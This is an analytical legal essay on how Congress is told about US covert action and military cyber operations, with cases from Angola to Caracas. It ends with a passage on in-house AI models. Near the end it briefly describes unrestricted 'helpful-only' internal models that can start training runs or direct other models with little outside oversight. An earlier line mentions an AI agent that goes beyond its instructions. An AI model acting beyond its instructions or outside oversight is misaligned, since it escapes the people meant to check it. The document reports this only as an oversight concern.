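Defenders answer that a sensible government combines the CIA's skill at finding people with special operations forces' skill at seizing them. The failed 1980 hostage rescue in Iran is their strongest example of soldiers being unable to get the intelligence they needed. The capture of Maduro shows the benefit of cooperation, whether or not the operation was legal. Defenders can also cite Wall, who argues that such cooperation is lawful.

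The bin Laden raid also supports the defenders. The operation would have answered to the President under either military or CIA authority, and the covert action rules were stricter about notifying Congress, because the military normally reports a raid afterwards. If Obama's officials wanted the least congressional oversight, CIA authority was an odd choice. They may instead have wanted to act despite Pakistan's objections, but the legal basis for that advantage is doubtful.

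The defenders explain well why the two organizations should work together, but not why Congress should learn less when the President changes which one is in command. The charter of the Army's Intelligence Support Activity dealt with this problem in 1983 by applying both sets of rules to the unit. A similar rule for joint operations would require notice to the intelligence and defense committees whenever the CIA and special operations forces both had a significant part. The President could still choose which organization commands, but would have less reason to base that choice on how much Congress would learn.

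## Cyber operations between espionage, covert action and attack

Cyber operations fit the legal categories less well than raids do, because the same access to a foreign network can be used for spying now and sabotage later. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, quotes the journalist David Sanger's remark that an implant used for surveillance "can be repurposed as a weapon". Watford, an Army lawyer, thinks Sanger understates the problem, because one operator can collect intelligence, prepare an attack and carry it out within minutes, or do all three at the same time. Each activity still has its own rules on who approves it and which congressional committees are told.

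Location is also hard to determine, since an attack on a computer in one country may pass through servers in several others. In March 2010 Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post* described a 2008 military attack on an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to watch extremists. American commanders feared that people were using the forum to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. The CIA objected that it would lose intelligence, but the military shut the forum down and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

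### The dispute of 2010

In 2010 the new Cyber Command wanted authority to attack computers anywhere in the world. Chesney, drawing on press reports, describes the argument that followed. The CIA held that attacks outside war zones were covert action and therefore its job. Pentagon officials replied that attacking an enemy's networks was military work and part of the fight against al-Qaeda, which did not stay inside war zones. The Justice Department's draft opinion that year did not settle the question.

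Both sides could cite the 1991 understanding on traditional military activities. Cyber Command could easily meet the tests of military command and anticipated hostilities, but an anonymous attack not followed by open fighting would fail the test of public acknowledgment.

According to emptywheel's *Congress to DOD you must start briefing us on cyberwar now* (2011), a House defense bill in May 2011 authorized "clandestine" cyber operations against targets covered by the 2001 authorization for the use of force, and in defense of the Pentagon's own systems. Chesney noted that the word "clandestine" made these operations traditional military activities. The law Congress passed that December dropped the word and merely affirmed that the military could conduct offensive cyber operations when the President directed.

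### The answer of 2018

Congress settled the point in August 2018. Under section 394 of Title 10, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute, so it needs no finding. The official text, govinfo's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, sets these conditions:

- It must be a military activity in cyberspace, or a preparatory action associated with one.
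- The President or the Secretary of Defense must authorize it.
- The intent must be that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It must serve one of the purposes that the section lists.

An operation can qualify as part of a military plan that the President or the Secretary has approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by" either of them. It can also qualify by deterring or defending against attacks on the United States or the Pentagon's systems, or by supporting "information related capabilities", a military term for tools of influence such as psychological operations and deception. On the broadest reading, "or as directed" would cover almost anything the Secretary ordered, so the list would exclude little.

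Section 394 is much looser than the 1991 understanding. It allows the military to act "short of hostilities" and in places where there is no fighting, which defeats the CIA's argument about war zones. The government never has to acknowledge the larger operation. All that remains of the old requirement of a military commander is the word "military", which the section does not define.

Congress also used "clandestine" in an unusual sense. In 2011 emptywheel had used the word in its doctrinal sense, for operations that the government wanted to keep undiscovered but would not deny. Section 394 instead nearly copies the definition of covert action. The main difference is that section 394 refers to hiding the operation, while the covert action statute refers to hiding the government's role. A lawyer could argue that section 394 does not cover a blackout that everyone recognizes as a cyberattack,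 because only the sponsor is hidden. The executive branch is unlikely to accept that reading, which would exclude many attacks that the victims notice.

### Notice of sensitive operations and cyber weapons

The Secretary must cover clandestine cyber operations in a quarterly briefing to the defense committees. Section 395, in the text that GovInfo published in August 2025, requires the Secretary to notify the same committees in writing no later than 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation".

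The section covers offensive and defensive operations by the armed forces. The operation must be intended to achieve a "cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organization or a country. It does not count if the United States is openly fighting that country. The operation must also have a medium or high rating on at least one of the following, unless the Secretary decides that it deserves notice anyway:

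- the estimate of collateral effects;
- the intelligence that the United States stands to gain or lose;
- the probability of political retaliation;
- the probability of detection, when the operators mean to stay hidden; or
- the collateral effects that actually result.

The executive branch assigns these ratings. The retaliation rating comes from the operation's planning papers, so the people who want to carry out an attack can influence whether Congress hears of it promptly.

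Section 396 requires the Secretary to send the defense committees a quarterly report with the combined results of the military's reviews of whether cyber weapons are legal under international law. The Secretary must also report within 48 hours when the military uses as a weapon any cyber capability that a military department has approved for that use. Taken literally, the 48-hour requirement does not cover unapproved capabilities, although Congress would presumably most want to know about their use.

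Both sections exempt covert action, which has its own rules, and training exercises to which the affected countries consent. Congress last rewrote the definition in section 395 in January 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary of selected provisions, lists no change to any of the three sections.

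### Code in a power grid

Suppose American operators go through a server in a third country to plant code in the control network of a hostile country's power company. The code sends back information about how the grid works and can cut the power on command. The United States and the hostile country are not at war.

If the NSA placed the code mainly to learn about the grid, the operation is intelligence collection. It needs no finding, even though the code could do damage, because the exception for intelligence collection depends on the operation's primary purpose. The general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed still applies.

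If the President assigns the CIA to pressure the foreign government with blackouts that the United States will deny causing, the operation is covert action. He must sign a finding before the agency places code for that purpose, although the agency may first study the network to see whether the plan is feasible. The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight normally receive notice before the operation begins. Because hospitals need electricity, the order to cut the power would probably be a "significant undertaking", which requires its own written notice.

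If Cyber Command places the same code under a war plan or at the Secretary's direction, section 394 makes the operation a traditional military activity, so no finding is required. The defense committees should hear about it in a quarterly briefing. If the military then uses the code to cut the power, it would almost certainly have to notify the committees within 48 hours under section 395, and also under section 396 if the code was an approved weapon.

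| Label | Who approves | Who is told | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | The agency, under its existing authority | The intelligence committees | As part of keeping them "fully and currently informed" |
| Covert action | The President, in a finding | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts |
| Clandestine military operation | The President or the Secretary of Defense | The defense committees | Quarterly, and within 48 hours after a sensitive operation or the use of an approved weapon |

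Oversight is weakest during the months or years when military code lies dormant. Section 395 applies to operations intended to achieve a cyber effect but does not define that term, so the Pentagon could argue that code waiting for a command has had no effect yet. It is also unclear when the 48 hours "following such operation" would begin if the code stays in place indefinitely. In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of cyber operations that prepare for physical attacks. Ali wrote before the 2021 amendment, but the current text still leaves room for that argument.

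The server in the third country barely affects these labels. Section 395's notice requirement depends on the country the operation is meant to affect, so merely passing through a German computer might not trigger it. Germany might see the matter differently, and planners should include its reaction when they assess the risk of political retaliation.

The legal classification of an operation can change when the same code is used for a different purpose. The NSA might use code implanted in a power grid to collect intelligence for two years before the Secretary of Defense orders Cyber Command to use it to cut the power. The congressional intelligence committees would have known about the access as an intelligence source, but notice of the attack would go to the defense committees.

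### One commander for the NSA and Cyber Command

Changing the label in this way is easier because one officer leads both organizations. Officials intended this "dual-hat" arrangement, which dates from 2010, to be temporary, according to MeriTalk.

In 2026, one person still leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd for both posts on March 10, by 71 votes to 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). Neither organization had had a permanent leader since President Trump fired General Timothy Haugh almost a year earlier. Senator Ron Wyden had delayed the vote over concerns about Rudd's experience and understanding of the limits on surveillance.

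Some of Trump's allies have long wanted to split the posts of NSA director and Cyber Command commander, and Rudd told senators that he would be objective if the question came up, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed NSA Cyber Command chief*. Congress has made a split harder by forbidding the Pentagon, in the 2026 defense act, to spend money on reducing the Cyber Command commander's responsibilities or authorities. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* describes this as effectively preserving the arrangement.

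Shared leadership leaves the two sets of reporting rules separate, but it affects decisions about when to attack. An attack often destroys the access that made it possible, so somebody has to decide whether the damage is worth the lost intelligence. In 2008 the CIA and the military argued over that question in front of other agencies. When the access belongs to the NSA, the same officer can speak for both sides. That saves time but removes a dispute that might have brought the plan to the attention of the White House or Congress.

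### Presidential policy and the CIA's cyber finding

In the month that section 394 became law, Trump also loosened the executive branch's own rules with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It replaced an Obama-era directive that required agencies to coordinate proposed cyber operations with one another. Its stated purpose was to let military commanders act more freely, according to Cooper and Chertoff (2026) in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. The memorandum is classified, but it let the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*.

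Later administrations have reopened the question more than once. The Biden administration began an interagency review. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher urged the President to keep the memorandum as it was, arguing that it gave the military the speed it needed to deter Russia (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*). That November CyberScoop reported that Biden was about to approve a revision that left most of the Pentagon's powers in place.

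By December 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to reexamine NSPM-13 as well, according to ThreatBeat's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. Cooper and Chertoff refer to "successor policies" without describing them. A President can change who approves a military cyber operation without asking Congress, as long as he or the Secretary authorizes the operation as section 394 requires.

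Zach Dorfman and three colleagues at Yahoo News reported in July 2020 that Trump had also widened the CIA's powers in 2018, signing a finding that let the agency approve many of its own covert cyber operations, which had previously needed the White House's consent. Former officials told them that the finding named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and made it easier for the CIA to damage infrastructure, publish stolen documents, and target banks and organizations it suspected of working for foreign intelligence services. The agency had reportedly carried out at least a dozen operations under the finding.

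The finding shows that the choice between the CIA and the military may have little effect on the level of approval in practice. A broad finding can let the agency select targets, much as NSPM-13 lets commanders do so. The rules on notice still differ, since the President had to report the finding to the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight.

### The lights in Caracas

American forces apparently used cyber operations in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Trump hinted that they had turned off the lights in Caracas, according to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command among the organizations that cleared a path for the helicopters. Neither man explained how the power failed, and the bombing could have caused some of the damage.

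If Cyber Command did cut the power, it needed no finding, even under the 1991 tests, because the blackout supported a raid that the government meant to acknowledge. Section 395 probably required written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours, since a blackout in a capital could easily cause medium or high collateral effects. The administration could have avoided that duty by arguing that the raid had already put the United States in open hostilities with Venezuela, but that argument would have been inconsistent with its efforts to play down the conflict.

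The exclusion for open hostilities matters more in a longer war. In March 2026 officials said Cyber Command had been among the "first movers" in the war with Iran, where it jammed communications. Once the United States acknowledges such a war, section 395 no longer requires prompt notice of cyber operations against the enemy country. The quarterly briefings continue, as does the duty to report the use of approved cyber weapons.

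### Private companies and foreign criminals

In August 2026 Trump added private companies to the military units and intelligence agencies that conduct cyber operations. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders a program in which vetted American companies break into the systems of foreign criminal groups to watch or disrupt them. Officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and they may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not make clear whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

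The memorandum defines surveillance by its "primary purpose of collecting information", including information for later attacks. This wording resembles the covert action statute's exception for spying. By design, the program allows the same access to serve both surveillance and attack, so the same company could first study a network and then propose to disable it.

Disrupting a gang of online fraudsters may not be covert action, because the definition requires an aim to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. If an operation did have such an aim, the government would probably rely on the exception for traditional law enforcement. If the host country had not consented, the main dispute would then be whether the law authorizes the hacking.

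The federal law against computer intrusion exempts lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff point out that no court has decided whether the exemption protects companies working for the government. They also warn that an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions would be acting outside government supervision and could expose the company using it to liability.

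Officials must assume that a criminal group is independent of any foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some governments use criminals as proxies, so an operation that officials classify as crime control could strike at a state. The program's directors must report on its status to two White House officials after 180 days and then every year. The public text of the memorandum does not require notice to Congress, but the memorandum also has a classified annex.

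### Whether the 2018 law ended the dispute

According to West (2021), in *The Rise of the “Fifth Fight” in Cyberspace*, Congress passed section 394 partly to end the argument between agencies. The law settled the question that divided the CIA and the Pentagon in 2010 by allowing the military to conduct secret cyberattacks outside war zones without calling them covert action. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that the new authorities had changed the command "from being a static to a very active force".

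The repeated reviews of NSPM-13 show that officials still disagree about who in the executive branch should approve an attack. Watford adds that section 394 does not address the overlap between military operations and intelligence collection, and warns that Congress will grow more distrustful of the Pentagon if it labels all such collection as preparation for battle.

West, a lawyer at Cyber Command, accepts that the military's new freedom came with less oversight and public accountability. This is clearest for influence operations. If the CIA secretly uses a hacked network to spread false stories abroad, the intelligence committees normally hear about it beforehand, but if Cyber Command does the same in support of "information related capabilities", the defense committees hear afterwards.

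Defenders of the law can argue that the intelligence committees lost less than it seems. Before 2018, those committees had no secure right to notice of military cyber operations, because the Pentagon could already call them traditional military activities. The defense committees gained the 48-hour rule in 2017. This fairly answers the charge that Congress as a whole no longer sees these operations, but nobody in Congress has a right to be told of an operation in time to object.

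Watford would go further and give the Armed Services committees oversight of the intelligence that military units collect. That would reduce the incentive to argue over labels, since the same members would hear about an operation whatever the Pentagon called it. But the intelligence committees would lose much of their remaining view of Cyber Command's work, making it hard for them to notice when the military and the CIA are trying to influence the same country. Sending the notices under sections 395 and 396 to both sets of committees would avoid that without requiring the military to wait for approval.

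## What Congress has done with what it was told

Congress cannot veto a covert action, so notice restrains a President only if the members he tells can influence what he does next. The case for notification therefore has four premises:

1. Officials correctly identify an activity as covert action.
2. They report it to Congress.
3. The members who hear about it can understand it and discuss it.
4. Those members can do something about it.

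Each premise has proved false at least once since 1975. Congress has still stopped or limited several operations, most visibly after the press had also learned of them.

### Operations that Congress did not hear about

Almost from the start, the two branches had to negotiate what counted as reportable covert action. In 1978 Frank Carlucci, then the CIA's deputy director, told the House intelligence committee that the Hughes-Ryan Amendment had left the agency's covert action capability "moribund". Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, reports that both committees then agreed that "general" findings could cover routine, low-risk work, and that a separate paper would describe the activities each finding allowed.

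Officials still disagree about whether the CIA's interrogation program after September 11 was a covert action. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2009 that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the program "began life as a covert action", while Dennis Blair, who had not yet seen the classified details, had told senators that it was not one. Either way, the Bush administration's initial notice to four members of Congress fell short of what the law requires.

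In May 2007 the House committee complained that the intelligence agencies had failed to report "a significant covert action activity", which it called a violation of the National Security Act. The agencies said the failure was inadvertent. The committee was "deeply troubled" that this could happen, whether by accident or by design, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. The committee did not publicly identify the operation.

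The committee proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action program at least once every three years. President Bush vetoed the final version of that year's intelligence bill over a clause restricting interrogation, and in 2009 the committee proposed the audits again. An auditor could catch a forgotten notice by comparing the CIA's programs with its reports to Congress, but would be less likely to catch an activity that nobody had labeled covert action.

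Leon Panetta had been CIA director for four months when he learned, on June 23, 2009, of a counterterrorism program that the agency had begun after September 11 and never reported to Congress. He canceled it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. Press accounts described a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and the *New York Times* reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA to conceal it. The House committee opened an investigation.

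Congress learned of the program because a new CIA director decided to disclose it. Defenders of the agency's earlier silence said it had nothing to report because the program had never become fully operational. But the duty to keep the committees informed extends to significant "anticipated" activities, and the CIA had been preparing this one, on and off, for almost eight years.

### The mines in Nicaragua's harbors

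Officials can also mention an operation without making members understand it. Early in 1984, the Reagan administration expected Congress to refuse more money for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and told the CIA to intensify the campaign. The agency's new attacks included mining harbors to keep ships away.

On April 6 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was behind the mines. The news surprised Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee and had supported the program. He wrote to CIA director William Casey that he was "pissed off". Casey replied that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings and had briefed another member separately.

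As Snider explains, most of the committee's members saw the mining as virtually an act of war and thought Casey should have given it far more emphasis. Four days after the article appeared, the Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan announced his resignation as the committee's vice chairman, accusing the CIA of trying to discredit Goldwater. He returned after Casey apologized and conceded that the notice had been inadequate.

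Casey's defense does not show that he met his duty to keep members "fully" informed, because a passing reference gave them no reason to weigh the danger to foreign ships. The episode also made the administration less likely to get the money it wanted.

### What a briefed member can do

Members complained about useless briefings before the Gang of Eight existed. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said of the briefings under Hughes-Ryan, "We were 'established eunuchs.'" He recalled that the briefings were oral and often cursory. Only the chairman, the senior minority member and one or two aides heard them, and none could tell the rest of the committee.

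Restricted notice today has similar limits. By custom, members take no notes and consult neither their staff nor a lawyer. Cumming reports that officials often brief the Gang of Eight one at a time, sometimes by secure telephone, and that it is unclear whether its members have ever asked to meet as a group. Block (2020) reports in *Turf Wars* that before the bin Laden raid, the administration told only the Gang of Eight, and not all at once.

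Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand in July 2003, after a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. He said that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected.

The interrogation program shows how such restrictions can weaken oversight. The CIA told the leaders of the two intelligence committees about its harsh methods in September 2002, after it had begun using them. Block notes that the four members received oral briefings and understood that they could not discuss the program even with committee colleagues. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman, who had recently become the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel to question the policy and advise against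 destroying videotapes of interrogations, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

The other members of the Senate committee got their first briefing on September 6, 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody, according to the committee's 2014 study. The study also found that the interrogations were far worse than the CIA had told policymakers, so the few members who were briefed earlier could not rely on what they heard. Congress did not write lasting limits on the CIA's methods into law until 2015, years after President Obama had ended the program by executive order.

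Peter Hoekstra, who led the Republicans on the House committee, rejected the idea that members who receive restricted briefings are powerless. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he said in 2009. He said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. His example shows that a President may listen to one member, but Hoekstra belonged to Bush's party. A member the President has no wish to please usually needs allies, and they are hard to find when the briefings are secret.

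Members can disclose secrets on the floor of Congress without being prosecuted, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects what they say there, although their own chamber can still discipline them. Either chamber can also meet in secret. Edward Boland, chairman of the House intelligence committee, arranged a secret session to inform the whole House about the contra program before a public debate on ending it.

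### Cutting off the money for Angola

The first covert action that Congress ended by denying it funds was in Angola. Three groups were fighting for control as the country prepared for independence from Portugal in November 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the communist group. In July, President Ford signed a finding that authorized more aid to the other two, and the administration briefed the six committees then entitled to notice.

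Senator Dick Clark, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, had heard one of those briefings. He traveled to Africa in August and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was helping one of the groups the United States supported. After the press reported this, CIA director William Colby publicly denied that the United States was directly supplying weapons. In November he admitted to the committee in closed session that it was providing arms, some through other governments. The *New York Times* obtained his testimony the next day.

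Clark proposed a ban on all spending in Angola by the CIA or the Pentagon, except to gather intelligence. The text that Ford signed into law on February 9, 1976, was Senator John Tunney's amendment to the defense spending bill, though Snider credits it to Clark. Clark's own longer-lasting ban followed in June.

Being notified gave Clark a reason to investigate, but the official briefings did not give him the facts that persuaded Congress. He learned of South Africa's role by traveling to the region. In a 1978 draft report on the Angola program, the Senate intelligence committee accused the CIA of "misinforming and misleading the Congress".

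### The Boland amendments

Congress first placed a narrow restriction on covert action in Nicaragua, then tightened it. Both intelligence committees knew that Reagan had signed a finding in December 1981 to train Nicaraguan exiles as fighters. The administration said it only wanted to stop Nicaragua from arming guerrillas in El Salvador, but the exiles, known as the contras, clearly meant to overthrow the Sandinistas.

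In December 1982 Representative Tom Harkin, who was not on the intelligence committee, proposed ending all support for the contras. Boland offered a milder substitute that banned support "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". The House passed it 411 to 0, and Reagan signed it. The ban covered only that purpose, so the administration could keep funding the contras as long as it claimed another.

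Two members of the Senate committee, Moynihan and Patrick Leahy, visited Central America early in 1983 and doubted that the CIA was obeying the law. Moynihan complained to Casey of "another half-ass jungle war". In July the House voted 228 to 195 to end support for the fighting. The Senate committee preferred to make Reagan sign a clearer finding, which he did in September after discussing it with Goldwater and other senators.

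Congress then capped contra funding at $24 million for the year and barred the CIA from adding money from its contingency reserve. When the money ran out in the spring of 1984, Reagan had to ask Congress for more, and by then the harbor mining had become public.

Reagan signed the second Boland amendment on October 12, 1984. It barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "engaged in intelligence activities" from spending money that "would have the effect" of supporting the contras' war, whatever the purpose. This closed the gap in the first Boland amendment but left another, because officials could argue that the National Security Council staff was not an intelligence agency. The staff then raised money from foreign governments and private donors.

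Both intelligence committees asked repeatedly in 1985 and 1986 whether the United States was responsible for the contras' weapons, and officials denied it. Meanwhile, Congress changed its mind about aiding the contras, approving $27 million in humanitarian aid in 1985 and a $100 million package, including weapons, in 1986.

### Conditions on aid to Angola's rebels

Congress repealed Clark's ban in August 1985. That November Reagan approved nonlethal aid to UNITA, the main Angolan rebel group, and the White House insisted on telling only the Gang of Eight. The full committees received briefings the following March, when he added weapons. Lee Hamilton, by then chairman of the House committee, objected that covert action should support a policy the public already understood, not change policy in secret. The House voted 229 to 186 against his proposal to require an open debate first.

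Around 1990 Congress tried attaching conditions to the aid. Two dissenting Democrats on the House intelligence committee worked with the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee's Africa subcommittee on a bill that tied American lethal aid to Soviet lethal aid, with both countries withdrawing theirs as Angola moved toward free elections. The Senate and President George H. W. Bush accepted the approach, according to an essay in Just Security by the subcommittee's former staff director. He quotes a senior official who later judged that the approach "had a positive effect on both sides".

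The author helped write the bill, so he has reason to think well of it. Angola did hold elections in 1992, but UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, rejected the results and went back to war. Even so, members of Congress had shaped a covert action through open legislation, with help from a committee that had no formal role in overseeing the CIA.

### Private objections over Suriname and Panama

Some operations reportedly ended before the public heard of them. In December 1982, Casey told the intelligence committees that the CIA planned to overthrow the government of Suriname, on South America's northern coast, by organizing a rebel force, according to congressional sources quoted by ABC Nightline (1983). Desi Bouterse, the country's military ruler, was moving closer to Cuba. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA planned to topple Surinam leader, ABC says* (1983) said that Reagan at first supported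 the plan but dropped it after strong opposition in Congress. The White House would not comment, and the sources had an interest in crediting Congress.

The record is better for Panama. In 1988 Reagan signed three findings aimed at removing Manuel Noriega, the country's military ruler. The third let the CIA work with dissident officers who might use force. It forbade help with an assassination but recognized that Noriega might die. The Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to have its chairman, David Boren, ask Reagan to withdraw the finding.

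The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989), summarizing a *New York Times* report, said that the committee had "rejected" the plan. The committee had no legal power to reject it but could cut the program's money, and Reagan's officials tried to address its concerns. They promised to warn Noriega if they learned that groups working with the CIA planned to kill him. President Bush withdrew that promise the next year.

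In October 1989 Panamanian officers tried to depose Noriega and failed. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said the committee's objections and funding cuts had hampered the administration. Boren answered that the committee had given the administration "all the money and authority" it wanted. Scowcroft's complaint was fair about the earlier plans, but it does not apply well to the October coup, whose leaders had turned down the CIA's help.

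### Cheerleaders and critics

Loch Johnson, a leading scholar of intelligence oversight, concluded that "cheerleaders" for the agencies had outnumbered "the champions of greater accountability" in Congress. The Just Security essay that quotes him argues that the committees failed to question why the CIA gave radical Islamic groups in Afghanistan a disproportionate share of its weapons in the 1980s, and that they did not challenge overconfident assumptions about arming Syrian rebels under Obama.

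Congress has sometimes pushed for more covert action than the executive wanted. In the early 1980s Representative Charles Wilson used his seat on the defense appropriations subcommittee to add $40 million for Afghan fighters, most of it for antiaircraft guns that the CIA considered unsuitable. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich got $18 million for covert action against Iran over the Clinton administration's initial objection, and the plan leaked within weeks.

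Snider's verdict is more favorable than Johnson's. He thinks most administrations back off if the committees still oppose a plan after a full discussion. He concedes that this has not happened often, but the possibility also leads the CIA to try to design operations that members will accept. Outsiders cannot count the plans that officials never sent to the President for that reason, so the committees' influence may be larger than the record shows.

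*Tip Toeing through the Tulips with Congress* tests congressional influence on a larger scale. It combines a study of the Congressional Record with statistical models of covert attempts at regime change during the Cold War, and finds that congressional attention made presidents less willing to try them. Attention increased the political damage a president could suffer and the risk to the operation, and its effect did not depend on written rules. This is good evidence that Congress makes a difference, but weaker evidence that the duty to notify does, since members can pay attention without formal notice and ignore the notices they get.

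*From consensus to fracture*, a study of the contra debates, argues that backbenchers outside the intelligence committees pushed the committees' members to be less deferential. Harkin's role in 1982 fits that account. Restricted notice removes this pressure because the colleagues most likely to object don't learn about the operation.

### Why members cannot simply sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has "standing", which requires a concrete injury of his own. Block cites several decisions against members of Congress. In *Harrington v. Bush* (1977), an appeals court held that Congressman Michael Harrington could not sue to stop allegedly illegal CIA activities. Harrington had earlier revealed secret testimony about Chile to the press. In 2020 the same court ruled that 215 members could not sue President Trump over an injury to Congress as a whole.

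Block proposes turning the Gang of Eight into a permanent joint committee with power to issue subpoenas and sue on Congress's behalf. He argues that a President who unlawfully withholds information about an intelligence program injures Congress as an institution, and that courts are more likely to hear a suit from a body that both chambers have authorized. The chair would come from one chamber and the vice chair from the other, and both would have to approve each subpoena or lawsuit. The chambers could create the committee by resolution, without the President's signature, though senators could filibuster the resolution.

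His plan would deal with programs that the President should have reported to the full intelligence committees but did not. It would help less when a briefing is lawful but members cannot use what they learn. It also assumes that the leaders somehow learn of the program, and that those in the President's own party would be willing to sue him.

According to Just Security's 2020 paper *Good Governance Papers No. 4 Oversight of the Intelligence Community*, subpoenas were of doubtful value because the executive branch had been resisting them successfully. Block answers with an example from September 2019, when the House committee's chairman publicly subpoenaed the acting Director of National Intelligence over a whistleblower complaint the administration had withheld. The subpoena added to the pressure that led to Trump's first impeachment. It worked through publicity, which members can use only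 when they are free to reveal that a dispute exists.

### Lawyers, notes and shared information

Extending Chesney's "Gang of Twelve" proposal from military operations to findings would be simpler, since it would only add committee lawyers to restricted briefings. A member could then ask one of them whether a plan was legal before objecting to it.

The executive branch has included staff when it suited, despite the usual objection that every extra person adds to the risk of a leak. In March 1986 Casey briefed the intelligence committees' staff directors as well as their leaders on Reagan's decision to send Stinger antiaircraft missiles to Afghanistan. Staff can also check what officials say. In 1984 a Senate committee aide went to Pakistan to find out whether weapons for the Afghan fighters were disappearing on the way, although CIA officers strongly objected.

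Cumming lists other options, such as letting members take notes, setting up formal consultation among the eight, and requiring notice to the full committees once the need for special secrecy has passed. The *Good Governance Papers* propose defining "fully and currently informed" in law. A definition might have helped in 1984, when Casey and the Senate committee disagreed about whether a brief mention was enough. Third Way's *Putting Intelligence Oversight on Stronger Footing* urged the Obama administration to accept a rule much like the one Congress passed in 2010 for members left out of restricted briefings.

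Committees also keep information from one another. Hathaway et al. warn that the Armed Services committees may approve a program to train foreign troops without knowing that the CIA already runs much the same program there. The intelligence committees may support a covert action without understanding how other countries would react if they discovered it. They oppose creating a single "super committee" for national security and want the existing committees to share more information instead.

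### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January 2027. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) urges the new Congress to demand answers about what it calls an assault on the intelligence community. *After the Midterms* (Wright and Goodman, 2026) discusses possible investigations of the Trump administration. *Lessons from a Century of Congressional Investigations* (Crespo, Hathaway and Malhotra, 2026) recommends that members study earlier inquiries for ways to make reforms last.

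The election does not change the party balance of the Gang of Eight, which always has four members from each party. But Democrats will chair both intelligence committees, so they will receive the signed copies of findings and decide what the committees investigate. They could examine whether the administration reported the CIA's strike in Venezuela as a significant undertaking.

Investigators will need officials who are willing to talk. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, July 2026) argued that firings and revoked security clearances were teaching intelligence staff to stay silent. That silence would also weaken congressional notification, which relies on people inside the agencies to point out that an operation needs a finding, as John McMahon did in 1985.

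A new law on notifying Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The new majorities could instead attach conditions to spending bills he wants to sign, as Congress did for Angola in 1976. The committees' leaders could also bring a lawyer to their next restricted briefing and take notes, since only custom forbids it, though officials might then refuse to brief them.

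## What AI developers must disclose about models used only in-house

Internal deployment means using an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, without releasing it to outsiders. Congress has a statutory right to be told about covert action, but no federal law written for AI yet gives any official a similar right to be told about a model that a company keeps in-house. The current disclosure duties come from the laws of three states and, on one reading, from European Union law.

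### Why outsiders may not notice

Customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it for weaknesses, and rivals study it. An in-house model has no outside users or testers, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that an in-house model may also run with fewer restrictions. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They can also let a model read private code, start training runs or direct other models.

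Leading developers already rely on AI for much of their own work. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that AI wrote about 90 percent of internal code and that the company's model, Claude, was helping to design its successor. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Because a company builds and tests each model before selling it, outsiders often cannot use its best model. In October 2026 the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof behind her paper refuting two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems.

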